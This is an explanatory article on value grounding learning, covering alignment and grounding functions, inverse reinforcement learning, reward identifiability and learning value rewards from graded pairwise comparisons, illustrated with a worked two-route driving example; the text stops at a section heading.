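# Learning what ethical values mean in a given context from demonstrations of behaviour

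## From the name of a value to a function that scores choices

Value grounding learning is an artificial intelligence technique that gives an ethical or social value, such as sustainability or fairness, a meaning that a computer can calculate with in a particular setting. It learns from evidence about which options serve the value better, usually comparisons that people make or behaviour that pursues the value. It produces a function that takes an option, such as a car trip or a medical treatment, and returns a number for how well that option serves the value. The technique is part of research on multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that studies many autonomous programs (and often people) acting in a shared environment. It is intended for developers of software that makes choices on people's behalf and has to explain those choices in terms those people recognise.

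A scoring function is needed because the name of a value is not enough to rank choices. Plenty of travellers would like their trips to be sustainable, but to compare two trips, someone has to decide whether fuel, carbon dioxide or noise counts, and how much of each. The meaning of a value can also differ between groups. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) give an example in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* from their work on uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supported older people rejected this reading, because older people usually ask for help and seldom volunteer. There, fairness came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Software that applied the first community's rule to the second would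 have marked most of the older members as unfair.

Writing a scoring rule by hand for each setting is difficult, judging by research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the hand-written scoring rules in 19 publications and found that 13 had terms that reward a style of driving instead of the result the designer wants. One rule penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. Others rewarded steering straight at all times or keeping to the centre of the lane. Most of the rules also failed simpler tests, such as whether the rule scores the better of two trips higher when people agree on which is better. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their classification involves judgement, and their sample consists of research papers, not cars on the road. Still, specialists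 wrote these rules for a task that most adults understand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that ill-defined terms can lead to unsafe driving, and notes that driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road.

In *Autonomía basada en valores*, Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues give three reasons for distrusting values coded by hand from surveys or interviews. Interpretations differ between contexts and social groups, people often don't know which values drive their own decisions, and the resulting numbers are difficult to calibrate. They propose learning the scoring function from examples instead.

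### A car trip in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that earn as much reward as possible. The example of a drive across a city is enough to introduce these terms.

- A **state** is the situation at one moment. On a road map it can be the stretch of road that the car is on.
- An **action** is a choice open to the driver in that state, such as which road segment to take at the next intersection.
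- **Features** are measurable properties of a state or an action, here the average travel time and the average fuel consumption on a segment.
- A **trajectory** is a sequence of states and actions, for instance one whole trip. It becomes a **demonstration** when an agent chose it and a researcher uses it as evidence of what the agent was pursuing.
- A **policy** is a rule that fixes which action the driver takes in each state, or with what probability.
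- A **reward function** scores each action in each state. A **cost function** is the same thing with the sign reversed, so two units of fuel are a cost of 2 or a reward of −2.

A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. On a road map, a given turn always leads to the same street. In other settings, the next state depends partly on chance and can also depend on rules of conduct. For example, an illegal action may lead to one state if somebody detects and punishes it and to another if nobody does.

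### Alignment functions, grounding functions and value systems

The definitions that follow come from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). They start from a list of value labels, v₁ to vₘ, which are only names at this point, and a set E of options. Depending on the setting, the options are either the alternatives themselves, as with routes, or their outcomes, as with government policies.

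An **alignment function** for a value v assigns a real number to every option:

A_v : E → ℝ

The function gives one option a number at least as high as another's exactly when that option serves v at least as well. It also has to be computable from features. For means of transport, Billhardt and colleagues suggest a sustainability score that falls as carbon dioxide emissions rise.

The **grounding function** collects the alignment functions of all the values in the setting, so that each option receives a list of scores:

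G_V(e) = (A_v₁(e), …, A_vₘ(e))

None of this yet tells anyone what to choose. An agent's **value system** is its ranking of the options once it has taken every value into account. The ranking covers every pair of options and allows ties. A formula can represent it:

A_j(e) = f_j(A_v₁(e), …, A_vₘ(e))

Here f_j is how agent j combines the scores. In the sequential model, this is a weighted sum with no negative weights, and the weights show how important each value is to the agent. A value system is only a ranking, so many formulas can represent the same value system. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two formulas equivalent when they rank all the options in the same order.

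The running example has two routes between the same two places. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre. Route 2 follows a highway and takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. Efficiency is negative travel time and sustainability is negative fuel cost, so scores closer to zero are better. The agent considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
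|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

Route 2 scores higher overall, even though route 1 is more efficient and efficiency counts double. (One sentence in the paper names the wrong route as the more efficient, but the paper's numbers and formula agree with the table.) Route 1 is ahead by 0.3 on efficiency, which doubles to 0.6, but behind by 0.8 on sustainability. It would score higher overall only if efficiency weighed more than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. A method that applied the values strictly in order of importance, using the second only to break ties on the first, would have picked route 1.

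The example also shows why nobody should read the weights by themselves. Suppose we measure time in units half as long, so that the efficiency scores become −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −9.2 for route 1 and −9.6 for route 2, and the choice flips even though the roads are the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that "twice as important" has a definite meaning only relative to a particular grounding function. An error of scale in the grounding therefore carries over into any conclusion about what an agent cares about.

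### Two things to learn

With the definitions in place, the learning problem splits in two.

- **Value grounding learning** infers the alignment function of each value from data about which options serve that value better. The question put to people concerns one value at a time: which of these two trips is the more sustainable, and by how much?
- **Value system identification** takes a grounding function as given and infers how one agent combines the values, from choices that the agent made with all of them in play.

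The two tasks differ in what their data are about. A traveller's choice of the highway is evidence of her priorities, while an expert's judgement that the highway trip is more sustainable is evidence of what "sustainable" means, and the expert may well drive through the centre herself. The tasks can also run separately, so the grounding function could come from questionnaires and the weights from observed choices. Grounding has had less attention than learning the weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, calls it an often overlooked part of building software that reasons about values.

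### From a whole trip to its single steps

An alignment function for trajectories would be hard to learn if every possible trip through a city needed a score of its own. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of a reward over its steps:

A_v(τ) = R_v(s₀, a₀) + R_v(s₁, a₁) + … + R_v(sₙ, aₙ)

Here τ is the trajectory, and R_v scores a single action in a single state with respect to v. Learning what sustainability means then amounts to learning R_v, a function of features such as fuel consumption on one stretch of road. The sum uses R_v to score whole trips, including those that nobody has compared.

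Suppose that route 1 has three segments, with efficiency scores of −0.5, −0.8 and −0.5 and sustainability scores of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.6. (The split is invented, but the totals match the table.) An agent with weights 2 and 1 can combine the two scores for each segment, which gives −1.5, −2.5 and −1.6. These add up to −5.6, the same total as before, because applying the weights before or after adding up the segments gives the same result. The agent's value system therefore acts as one ordinary reward function, and standard methods for finding the best policy apply to it without change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this model a Markov Value Decision Process. It has the usual states, actions and transitions, but one reward function for each value instead of a single reward.

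Additivity assumes that a given action in a given state contributes the same amount to the value wherever it falls in the trajectory and whatever came before it. This is nearly true of fuel consumption, and exactly true in the example, where consumption depends on the type of road and not on the driver's style. It is not true of fairness as balanced give and take. Osman and d'Inverno propose to measure this kind of fairness by the ratio between a member's requests for help and her offers, and a ratio can't be computed by adding up a fixed score for each request and each offer. Whether a value is additive also depends partly on what the modeller chooses to record. Adding the missing history to the state, here a running count of requests and offers, can often make the value additive, but it enlarges the set of states and leaves more to learn.

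### What the model takes as given

Learning starts with a given list of value labels. Researchers separately identify which values matter in a setting, by talking to stakeholders or analysing texts. If safety is missing from the list, learning from comparisons about sustainability will not add it.

A stronger assumption is that the members of the society understand each value in roughly the same way, so that one grounding function can represent them all. This assumption is useful because two agents' weights are comparable only if they apply to the same scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider it reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, where values like autonomy and beneficence (doing good to the patient) have largely agreed meanings, but they concede that it can fail, for example in multicultural societies. Billhardt and colleagues similarly note that nearly everyone takes saving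 time to mean arriving sooner, whereas justice and freedom may mean very different things to different groups. The two uHelp communities are a small example of the failure, since a single fairness function learned from both at once would have fitted neither. One could learn a separate function for each community, but that requires knowing beforehand who belongs to which community, and how far people agree has to be determined from data.

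The model also assumes that agents choose mainly according to their values and that other motives only break ties. If a driver took the city route to pass a friend's house, the model would wrongly attribute that choice to the driver's values.

Finally, the model is consequentialist: it scores an option by how far it promotes or demotes each value. It includes no duties that hold regardless of the score, and it ignores the character of the person acting. Human moral judgement often does not work this way, and much of it seems to be fast and intuitive. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this and propose a narrower hypothesis, still to be tested on real cases, that such a model can represent the outcomes of people's deliberation closely enough even if the process is different. Hand-built approaches are somewhat more flexible. Osman and d'Inverno note that a property in their framework can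 attach to an action itself, as in a rule that lying is never acceptable. A reward function over states and actions can imitate such a rule by scoring every lie very low, but a large enough gain on another value will still outweigh the penalty.

### Where the idea came from

Value grounding learning grew partly out of the broader problem of building a machine that learns what to value. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses that problem for machines far more capable than people. Soares argued that nobody could safely write down the goals of such a machine. One of his examples is a proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then have a machine bring about as many of them as possible. The highest-scoring outcome would be vast numbers of mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. Forbidding the dolls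 would not help much, because the machine would still maximise the same count through another loophole. People also cannot write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video, so they train systems to do it. Soares proposed treating goals the same way, by using labelled examples to train a system to rate outcomes.

Soares lists several ways that learning values from labelled examples could go wrong. He retells a well-known parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. All the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to detect brightness instead. Labelled examples of value can mislead in the same way, and the error may be harder to notice. Value grounding learning carries the same risk, though its task is much smaller. It covers one setting and a fixed list of labels, with a separate function for each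 label. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues know of no proposal that addresses the whole of Soares's problem.

Value grounding learning also builds on work in multi-agent systems in which people define the meanings of values by hand. Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a branching diagram, with the abstract word at the top, more specific meanings below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom, such as the ratio of requests to offers. People supply those properties after discussing the setting. Value grounding learning keeps the idea that a value needs a computable meaning in each context, but replaces the hand-written properties with a function fitted to data.

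Many other methods aim at behaviour that suits people without representing any particular value. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot's objective throughout is to maximise this reward, which it gradually learns more about. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn that the person wants coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a person who acts efficiently, as if the robot were not there, generally does not teach it as well as she could.

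The robot ends up with an estimate of one reward function for one person. If she prefers the highway, that function will favour the highway, but it need not contain a separate quantity for sustainability that someone could inspect or apply to another driver. A grounding function separates the shared meaning of the values from each person's priorities. For a driver who weighs efficiency three times as heavily as sustainability, the same four scores give −7.4 for route 1 and −7.5 for route 2. The recommendation moves to the city centre without the system having to relearn what either value means.

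## Inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour, and what stays undetermined

Suppose a fleet manager asks experienced drivers to cross a city as sustainably as they can, and records their routes. Nobody has scored the roads, but the routes are evidence about R_v, the reward function for sustainability. Inverse reinforcement learning uses records like these to look for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning computes a policy from a given reward.

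### Rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a problem in which only the reward is unknown. The learner has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the demonstrator's whole policy. They assume that this policy is optimal. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. In the basic version, the reward depends only on the state.

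If the policy π is optimal, the action it picks in a state s must lead to a future at least as good as any other action a would:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the demonstrator's expected discounted reward from s′ onwards. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition by cancelling the reward of the current state, which the demonstrator receives whichever action she takes. V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality in those rewards. The observed policy is optimal for exactly those reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities.

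Many different rewards always fit the demonstrated behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. To choose one, Ng and Russell proposed taking the reward that separates the demonstrated policy from other policies by the widest margin, which linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find efficiently. They presented this as a heuristic, and the demonstrator's own reward need not be the one with the widest margin.

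*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a way to match the demonstrators' expected reward without having to identify their reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected reward depends only on the weights and its average feature totals. In the running example, the city centre route takes 1.8 units of time and uses 2.0 of fuel, while the highway takes 2.1 and uses 1.2. Drivers who take the highway on nine trips out of ten average 2.07 units of time and 1.28 of fuel. Any policy with these averages has the same expected reward as the drivers, whatever the weights are. The algorithm searches for weights under which the drivers outscore every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights put the drivers ahead by a clear margin.

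Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure ends after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward. They also acknowledged that it may never recover that reward. This is acceptable for a program that only has to drive like the expert. But a grounding function also has to score trips that no good driver would take, so value grounding requires learning the reward itself.

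### A probability for every trajectory

Many different mixtures of trips can have the same average time and fuel. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possibilities. They take the most even distribution that still matches the drivers' averages, so that the model adds as little as possible to what the data contain. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, this distribution has an exponential form:

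P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories between the same start and destination, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula applies unchanged when each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map. When outcomes are uncertain, it is also multiplied by the transition probabilities along the trajectory.

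The highway scores 0.8 higher than the city centre on sustainability, so the model predicts that drivers take it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. Two routes with equal scores would each get half the trips. The model therefore allows for demonstrators choosing the worse route, but makes this less likely as the difference in scores grows.

Learning means adjusting the reward until the recorded trips are as probable as possible. If θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward and L for the average log-probability of a demonstration, the direction of improvement is

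∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ_D(s,a) − μ_θ(s,a)) · ∂R_θ(s,a)/∂θ

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Here μ_D is the visitation count of the demonstrations, which is how often they take each action in each state per trip, and μ_θ is the count that the current reward predicts. An action that the drivers take more often than predicted gets a higher reward, and one they take less often gets a lower reward.

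Suppose the reward is −θ times the fuel consumed, and θ starts at 1. The model predicts the highway on 69% of trips, but the drivers took it on 90%. The observed share is 0.21 above the predicted share for the highway and 0.21 below it for the centre, which gives a gradient of 0.21 × (−1.2) − 0.21 × (−2.0) = 0.168. The gradient is positive, so θ should rise until it reaches about 2.75, where the predicted highway share is also 90%.

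### The algorithm step by step

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so the reward can depend on the features in more complicated ways. Their version counts visits to states, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count state-action pairs. With that change, the procedure is as follows.

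1. Count how often the demonstrations take each action in each state, which gives μ_D.
2. Use the network to compute R_θ(s,a) for every state and action.
3. Find the policy for this reward by soft value iteration. Set V to 0 at the destination, then repeat two updates until the numbers settle: Q(s,a) = R_θ(s,a) + Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′), and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), where the last sum runs over the actions. The policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
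4. Place all the probability at the starting state and move it forward one step at a time with the policy and the transition probabilities. Adding up how much passes through each action gives μ_θ.
5. Subtract μ_θ from μ_D, send the difference back through the network to adjust θ, and return to step 2.

The iteration is "soft" because it replaces the maximum used in ordinary planning with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In the two-route example, V at the start is log(exp(−1.2) + exp(−2.0)) = −0.83, so the probability of the highway is exp(−1.20 + 0.83), again 69%. The procedure does not need to list all possible trips, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

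Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on small simulated problems whose true rewards they knew, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It performed about as well as the best existing methods on an established benchmark, and outperformed them on a new one where the reward varied sharply with the features. The method evidently tolerates a good deal of random error, but more data do not average out errors that always point the same way.

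### When every demonstration pursues one value

None of these five steps refers to values. The result is a reward for sustainability only because every driver was pursuing sustainability, and someone has to attest that they were. The designer then repeats the procedure for efficiency and each of the other values, using a separate set of demonstrations for each.

The assumption that choices follow mainly from values now has to hold for a single value, which is harder for people to satisfy. Suppose the drivers were asked to save fuel but, out of habit, gave equal weight to time. The highway takes 0.3 longer, so its advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 and its expected share of trips falls from 69% to 62%. A learner that treats these choices as driven only by sustainability will include the drivers' dislike of long trips in what "sustainability" means.

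The scale of the learned reward is a problem even when the drivers do exactly as asked. Drivers who take the highway on 90% of trips give a θ of about 2.75, and drivers who take it on 99% give about 5.74. Each route uses the same amount of fuel in both cases, but the learned sustainability reward is about twice as large for the more careful group. If the efficiency reward is learned from a less careful group, the two scores are on different scales, and an agent's weights of 2 and 1 no longer represent the same trade-off. If the drivers never take the centre, no finite θ fits best, and the estimate grows until training stops.

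### Three actions, a constant and a potential

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate a more basic gap with an example that has one state and three actions, a, b and c. The demonstrator always chooses a. Any reward function that ranks a highest explains this behaviour perfectly, whether it ranks b above c or c above b. More demonstrations won't settle how b and c compare, because the demonstrator never chooses either.

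The gap is harmless while a is available and only one value counts. It matters when an agent combines values, as this table with invented numbers shows. The learned sustainability scores are consistent with every demonstration, and the agent gives both values a weight of 1.

| Action | True sustainability | Learned sustainability | Efficiency | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
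| a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The agent should choose b, but the learned function recommends c. When values are combined, the top option is regularly one that ranked only second or third for each value by itself, and perfect demonstrations provide the least information about those options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use graded comparisons for the grounding task.

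Imperfect demonstrators are more informative than ones who always choose the best action. If someone chooses a on 90% of occasions, b on 7% and c on 3%, then under the maximum-entropy model b has a higher reward than c by log(7/3), about 0.85. This inference depends on the assumption that worse actions are rarer, and it needs enough data to observe the rare choices.

A constant reward is the simplest example of a reward that is consistent with any behaviour. With a reward of 1 for every action and a discount factor of 0.9, the total over an endless process is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. For the same reason, adding a constant to any other reward leaves behaviour unchanged, but only if the process never stops or all trajectories have equal length. Suppose the city route has three segments and a sustainability total of −2.0, while the highway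 route has five segments and a total of −1.2. Adding −0.5 to each segment changes the totals to −3.5 and −3.7, which makes the city route the better one. A reward that is "correct up to a constant", a phrase that recurs in the theory, can therefore rank trips of different lengths wrongly.

Potential shaping is harder to notice. It picks a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every state and changes the reward of each step to

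R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds the potential of the state entered and subtracts that of the state left, so the intermediate terms cancel over a whole trajectory. The city route had segments with sustainability scores of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.6. If the three segments have potentials of 0, 1 and 0.5, the destination has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting, the scores become +0.5, −1.4 and −1.1, which still total −2.0. Every other route from the same start to the same destination also keeps its total, so no driver would choose a different route.

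The individual scores no longer describe sustainability, since burning fuel on the first segment now earns a bonus. Comparisons between trips with different starting points also fail. A driver who starts at the second segment burns less fuel than one who drives the whole route, and originally scored better, at −1.5 rather than −2.0. After shaping, the shorter trip scores −2.5 and looks worse. However, the best route between two fixed points stays the same even when several values are combined. If the reward for each value has its own potential, the potential for the agent's weighted total is the weighted sum of those potentials.

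### What the identifiability theorems add

A reward is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the behaviour would fix it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determined exactly how far it is from identifiable for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices. Such a demonstrator gives every action some probability and better actions more. Take any such policy π and any function v of the states. Exactly one reward produces that policy and has v as its value function:

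R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

The formula follows from rearranging the policy rule in step 3 above, with λ and γ put back in. The behaviour determines the first term, but v can be chosen freely. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The missing 100 are the values of v, and changing them amounts to potential shaping.

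*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended this to a range of data sources and identified exactly which changes to the reward cannot be determined from each one. Behaviour from noisy demonstrators cannot rule out potential shaping. If demonstrators always act optimally, their behaviour cannot rule out any change that keeps the same actions optimal, such as swapping b and c. It also places almost no constraint on the reward in states they never visit.

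Skalse and colleagues also allow rewards that depend on the next state, and then the data determine only the reward's average over possible next states. Suppose illegal parking leads to a fine half the time. A reward of −4 when fined and 0 otherwise has the same average as −2 in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour. If wardens later catch 90% of offenders, the first reward averages −3.6 and the second is still −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoids this failure because it scores only the state and the action. But a score that includes a potential contains a bonus for where a turn used to lead, and will be wrong if the city reroutes the street.

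Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are sufficient for computing a good policy in the same environment. Value grounding learning has a stricter requirement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require the learned functions to be equivalent to the true ones, meaning that both rank trajectories the same way for every set of weights an agent might have.

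Observing behaviour in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Behaviour depends on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads. A short-sighted agent's behaviour mostly reflects the immediate reward, while a patient agent's reflects both, so comparing the agents separates the two. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be determined up to a constant from two demonstrators who share it but have different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are not different enough if one potential in the first and another in the second can turn the reward into the same function. Cao and colleagues also show that a known deadline can replace the second environment. As the deadline approaches,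 the future counts for less, and the change in behaviour reveals the immediate rewards, provided that these stay the same over time and actions have varied enough effects.

Cao and colleagues' condition is difficult to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test on a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. With n states, two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that its rows give 2n − 1 independent equations.

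They also found that no number of experts can fully determine the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A bonus for every action on rainy days would not change any decision, so nobody can detect it from decisions. The inferred reward would still rank two trips in the same weather correctly, but it might wrongly rank a trip on a rainy day against one on a dry day.

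Restricting the reward to a few features makes it easier to identify, as Rolland and colleagues show. If sustainability can only be a multiple of fuel consumption, only one number is left to learn, and almost no potential can be added to the reward without breaking that restriction. The designer who chooses the features then decides much of what sustainability means. If the designer leaves out noise, the learned reward cannot treat noise as part of sustainability, whatever the demonstrations show.

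Recent theory extends these results but still leaves the reward partly undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends them from finite tables to general states and actions, such as a car's exact position and speed. The reward is still determined only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that have zero probability under the demonstrator's behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one representative from all the rewards that fit, and bounds the error in estimating it from limited data. More demonstrations bring the estimate closer to this representative, but they don't change the distance between the representative and the demonstrator's true reward.

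### Goals and errors

These theorems all assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) among others, describe inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of the demonstrator's planning. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from this description that a learner cannot separate an agent's goals from its errors using behaviour alone.

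The argument treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Suppose a driver takes the highway on 88% of trips. She may rate the highway 2 units above the centre and usually act on that preference. She may instead rate it 2 units below the centre and usually do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preference and follow a habit that happens to produce the same percentage. All three accounts predict the same trips, so observing more of them can't show which is correct. Observing her in a second city doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour there.

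Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations does not determine which reward a person has, even though some candidates sound far-fetched, such as one on which she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. An account in which she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does is very short. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe her forgetfulness, habits and mistaken beliefs as well as her goals. Choosing the shorter description will therefore tend to rule out the realistic one.

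The usual reply is to assume a planner, meaning a model of how people choose actions to get what they want. Assuming that people do better than chance rules out the reversed reading, and few would object to that. But it doesn't help with ordinary mistakes. Drivers who believe that the shortest route always burns the least fuel will drive through the city centre when asked to drive sustainably, and a learner that assumes they are competent will infer that sustainability means short distances. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume rational demonstrators, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely optimal, or noisy in the way the models require.

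Researchers now study how wrong the assumed model can be before the results become misleading. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this question together with identifiability, and builds on papers in which Skalse and Abate analysed such errors and measured how sensitive the inferred reward is to them. For example, suppose the highway trip consists of a detour that burns 0.6 units of fuel and a highway stretch that burns another 0.6, while the city trip consists of a direct segment that burns 0.3 and a congested stretch that burns 1.7. The totals are still 1.2 and 2.0, so 69% of the drivers take the detour. A learning algorithm that assumes drivers look only one segment ahead attributes the whole advantage to the detour itself, and scores it 0.8 above the direct segment even though it burns twice as much fuel.

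The mistaken score is a potential-shaped version of the true one. A planner that looks ahead would reproduce the drivers' routes exactly using the mistaken score, so comparing predicted and actual routes would not reveal the error. Cao and colleagues remark that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator. Wulfmeier and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake on a road map because soft value iteration carries the value of the destination back to every junction.

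Another approach is to treat the demonstrations as weak evidence. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) keep a set of candidate rewards under which the demonstrator does well, though not necessarily best. They train a policy against an adversary that searches this set for the reward on which the policy falls furthest short. In their experiments, the resulting policies outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks and in changed environments. The approach allows somewhat for imperfect demonstrators, but it produces a robust policy rather than a single reward, so a designer who needs one inspectable score for sustainability still has to choose among the candidates.

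The remaining option is to collect another type of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources that leave different aspects of the reward undetermined leave less undetermined together than either does alone, although they add that most sources leave similar aspects undetermined within a single environment. Researchers could, for example, ask people directly which of two trips is more sustainable. They would not need to model how a person plans a route, but they would still need a model of the person, because someone who is wrong about fuel will also answer wrongly. They could also ask about any two trips, including ones that a competent driver would never take.

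## Learning a value's reward from graded comparisons

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn groundings from judgements on pairs of trajectories. An expert judges which of two trips serves a value better, and by how much. Unlike perfect demonstrations, these judgements can also show how b and c compare in the three-action example.

The expert has to judge "by how much" because the grounding must support trade-offs between values. In the running example, the best route depends on whether a lead of 0.3 in efficiency outweighs a lead of 0.8 in sustainability, and knowing only which route is better on each value is not enough to decide that.

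### A label for each pair of trips

The data for one value consist of entries (τ, τ′, y), where the label y is a number between 0 and 1:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

A label of 0.5 means that both trips serve the value equally well. The label approaches 1 if τ serves it much better and 0 if τ′ does. With the city centre route as τ and the highway as τ′, the labels are

- sustainability: exp(−2.0) / (exp(−2.0) + exp(−1.2)) = 0.310
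- efficiency: exp(−1.8) / (exp(−1.8) + exp(−2.1)) = 0.574

The log-odds of a label, log(y / (1 − y)), give the difference between the two routes' scores. Here, log(0.310/0.690) = −0.8 and log(0.574/0.426) = 0.3. The label depends only on this difference, so two trips with sustainability scores of −12.0 and −11.2 would also get 0.310.

This formula is the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. Researchers normally use it to model probabilities, so 0.310 would mean that a judge who compared the two routes many times would pick the city centre as more sustainable 31% of the time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead use it as a fixed conversion. An expert who answers 0.310 is certain that the highway is more sustainable, and her answer measures how much more.

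### The loss and the training loop

A neural network with parameters θ computes a reward R̂ for each step, and its total over a trip is R̂(τ). Putting these totals into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the label that the network predicts:

p = exp R̂(τ) / (exp R̂(τ) + exp R̂(τ′))

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the expert's labels:

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

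The sum runs over all the pairs in the dataset D. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs.
2. Add up the network's rewards along each trip and compute p for each pair.
3. Move θ a small step against the gradient, which for one pair is (p − y) · (∂R̂(τ)/∂θ − ∂R̂(τ′)/∂θ).
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then train a separate network for the next value on that value's own labels.

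(The pseudocode in the accepted manuscript omits the loss's minus sign in step 3. Followed literally, it would push the predictions away from the labels.)

Suppose again that the reward is −θ times the fuel consumed, with θ starting at 0. The network scores both routes equally and predicts 0.5, but the label is 0.310. The gradient is 0.19 × (−2.0 + 1.2) = −0.152, so θ rises. It settles at 1, where the prediction matches the label. With demonstrations, θ depended on how careful the drivers were, but here the label fixes the scale of the reward.

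The loss at this point is 0.619, not 0, because cross-entropy can't fall below a minimum that depends on the labels. Anyone with the labels can calculate this minimum and use it as a check. If training stops well above it, the chosen form of reward function may be unable to fit the expert's judgements. For instance, she may be counting noise as part of sustainability when noise is not among the features.

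The loop never has to compute a policy, whereas maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning must compute one after every change to the reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues used this advantage in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), where they learned rewards from yes/no preferences between recorded Atari games. Their reward was a weighted sum of features that a network had already learned, so they could add up each game's features once and reuse the totals. This let them draw 100,000 plausible reward functions in five minutes on a laptop.

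### What yes/no answers leave open

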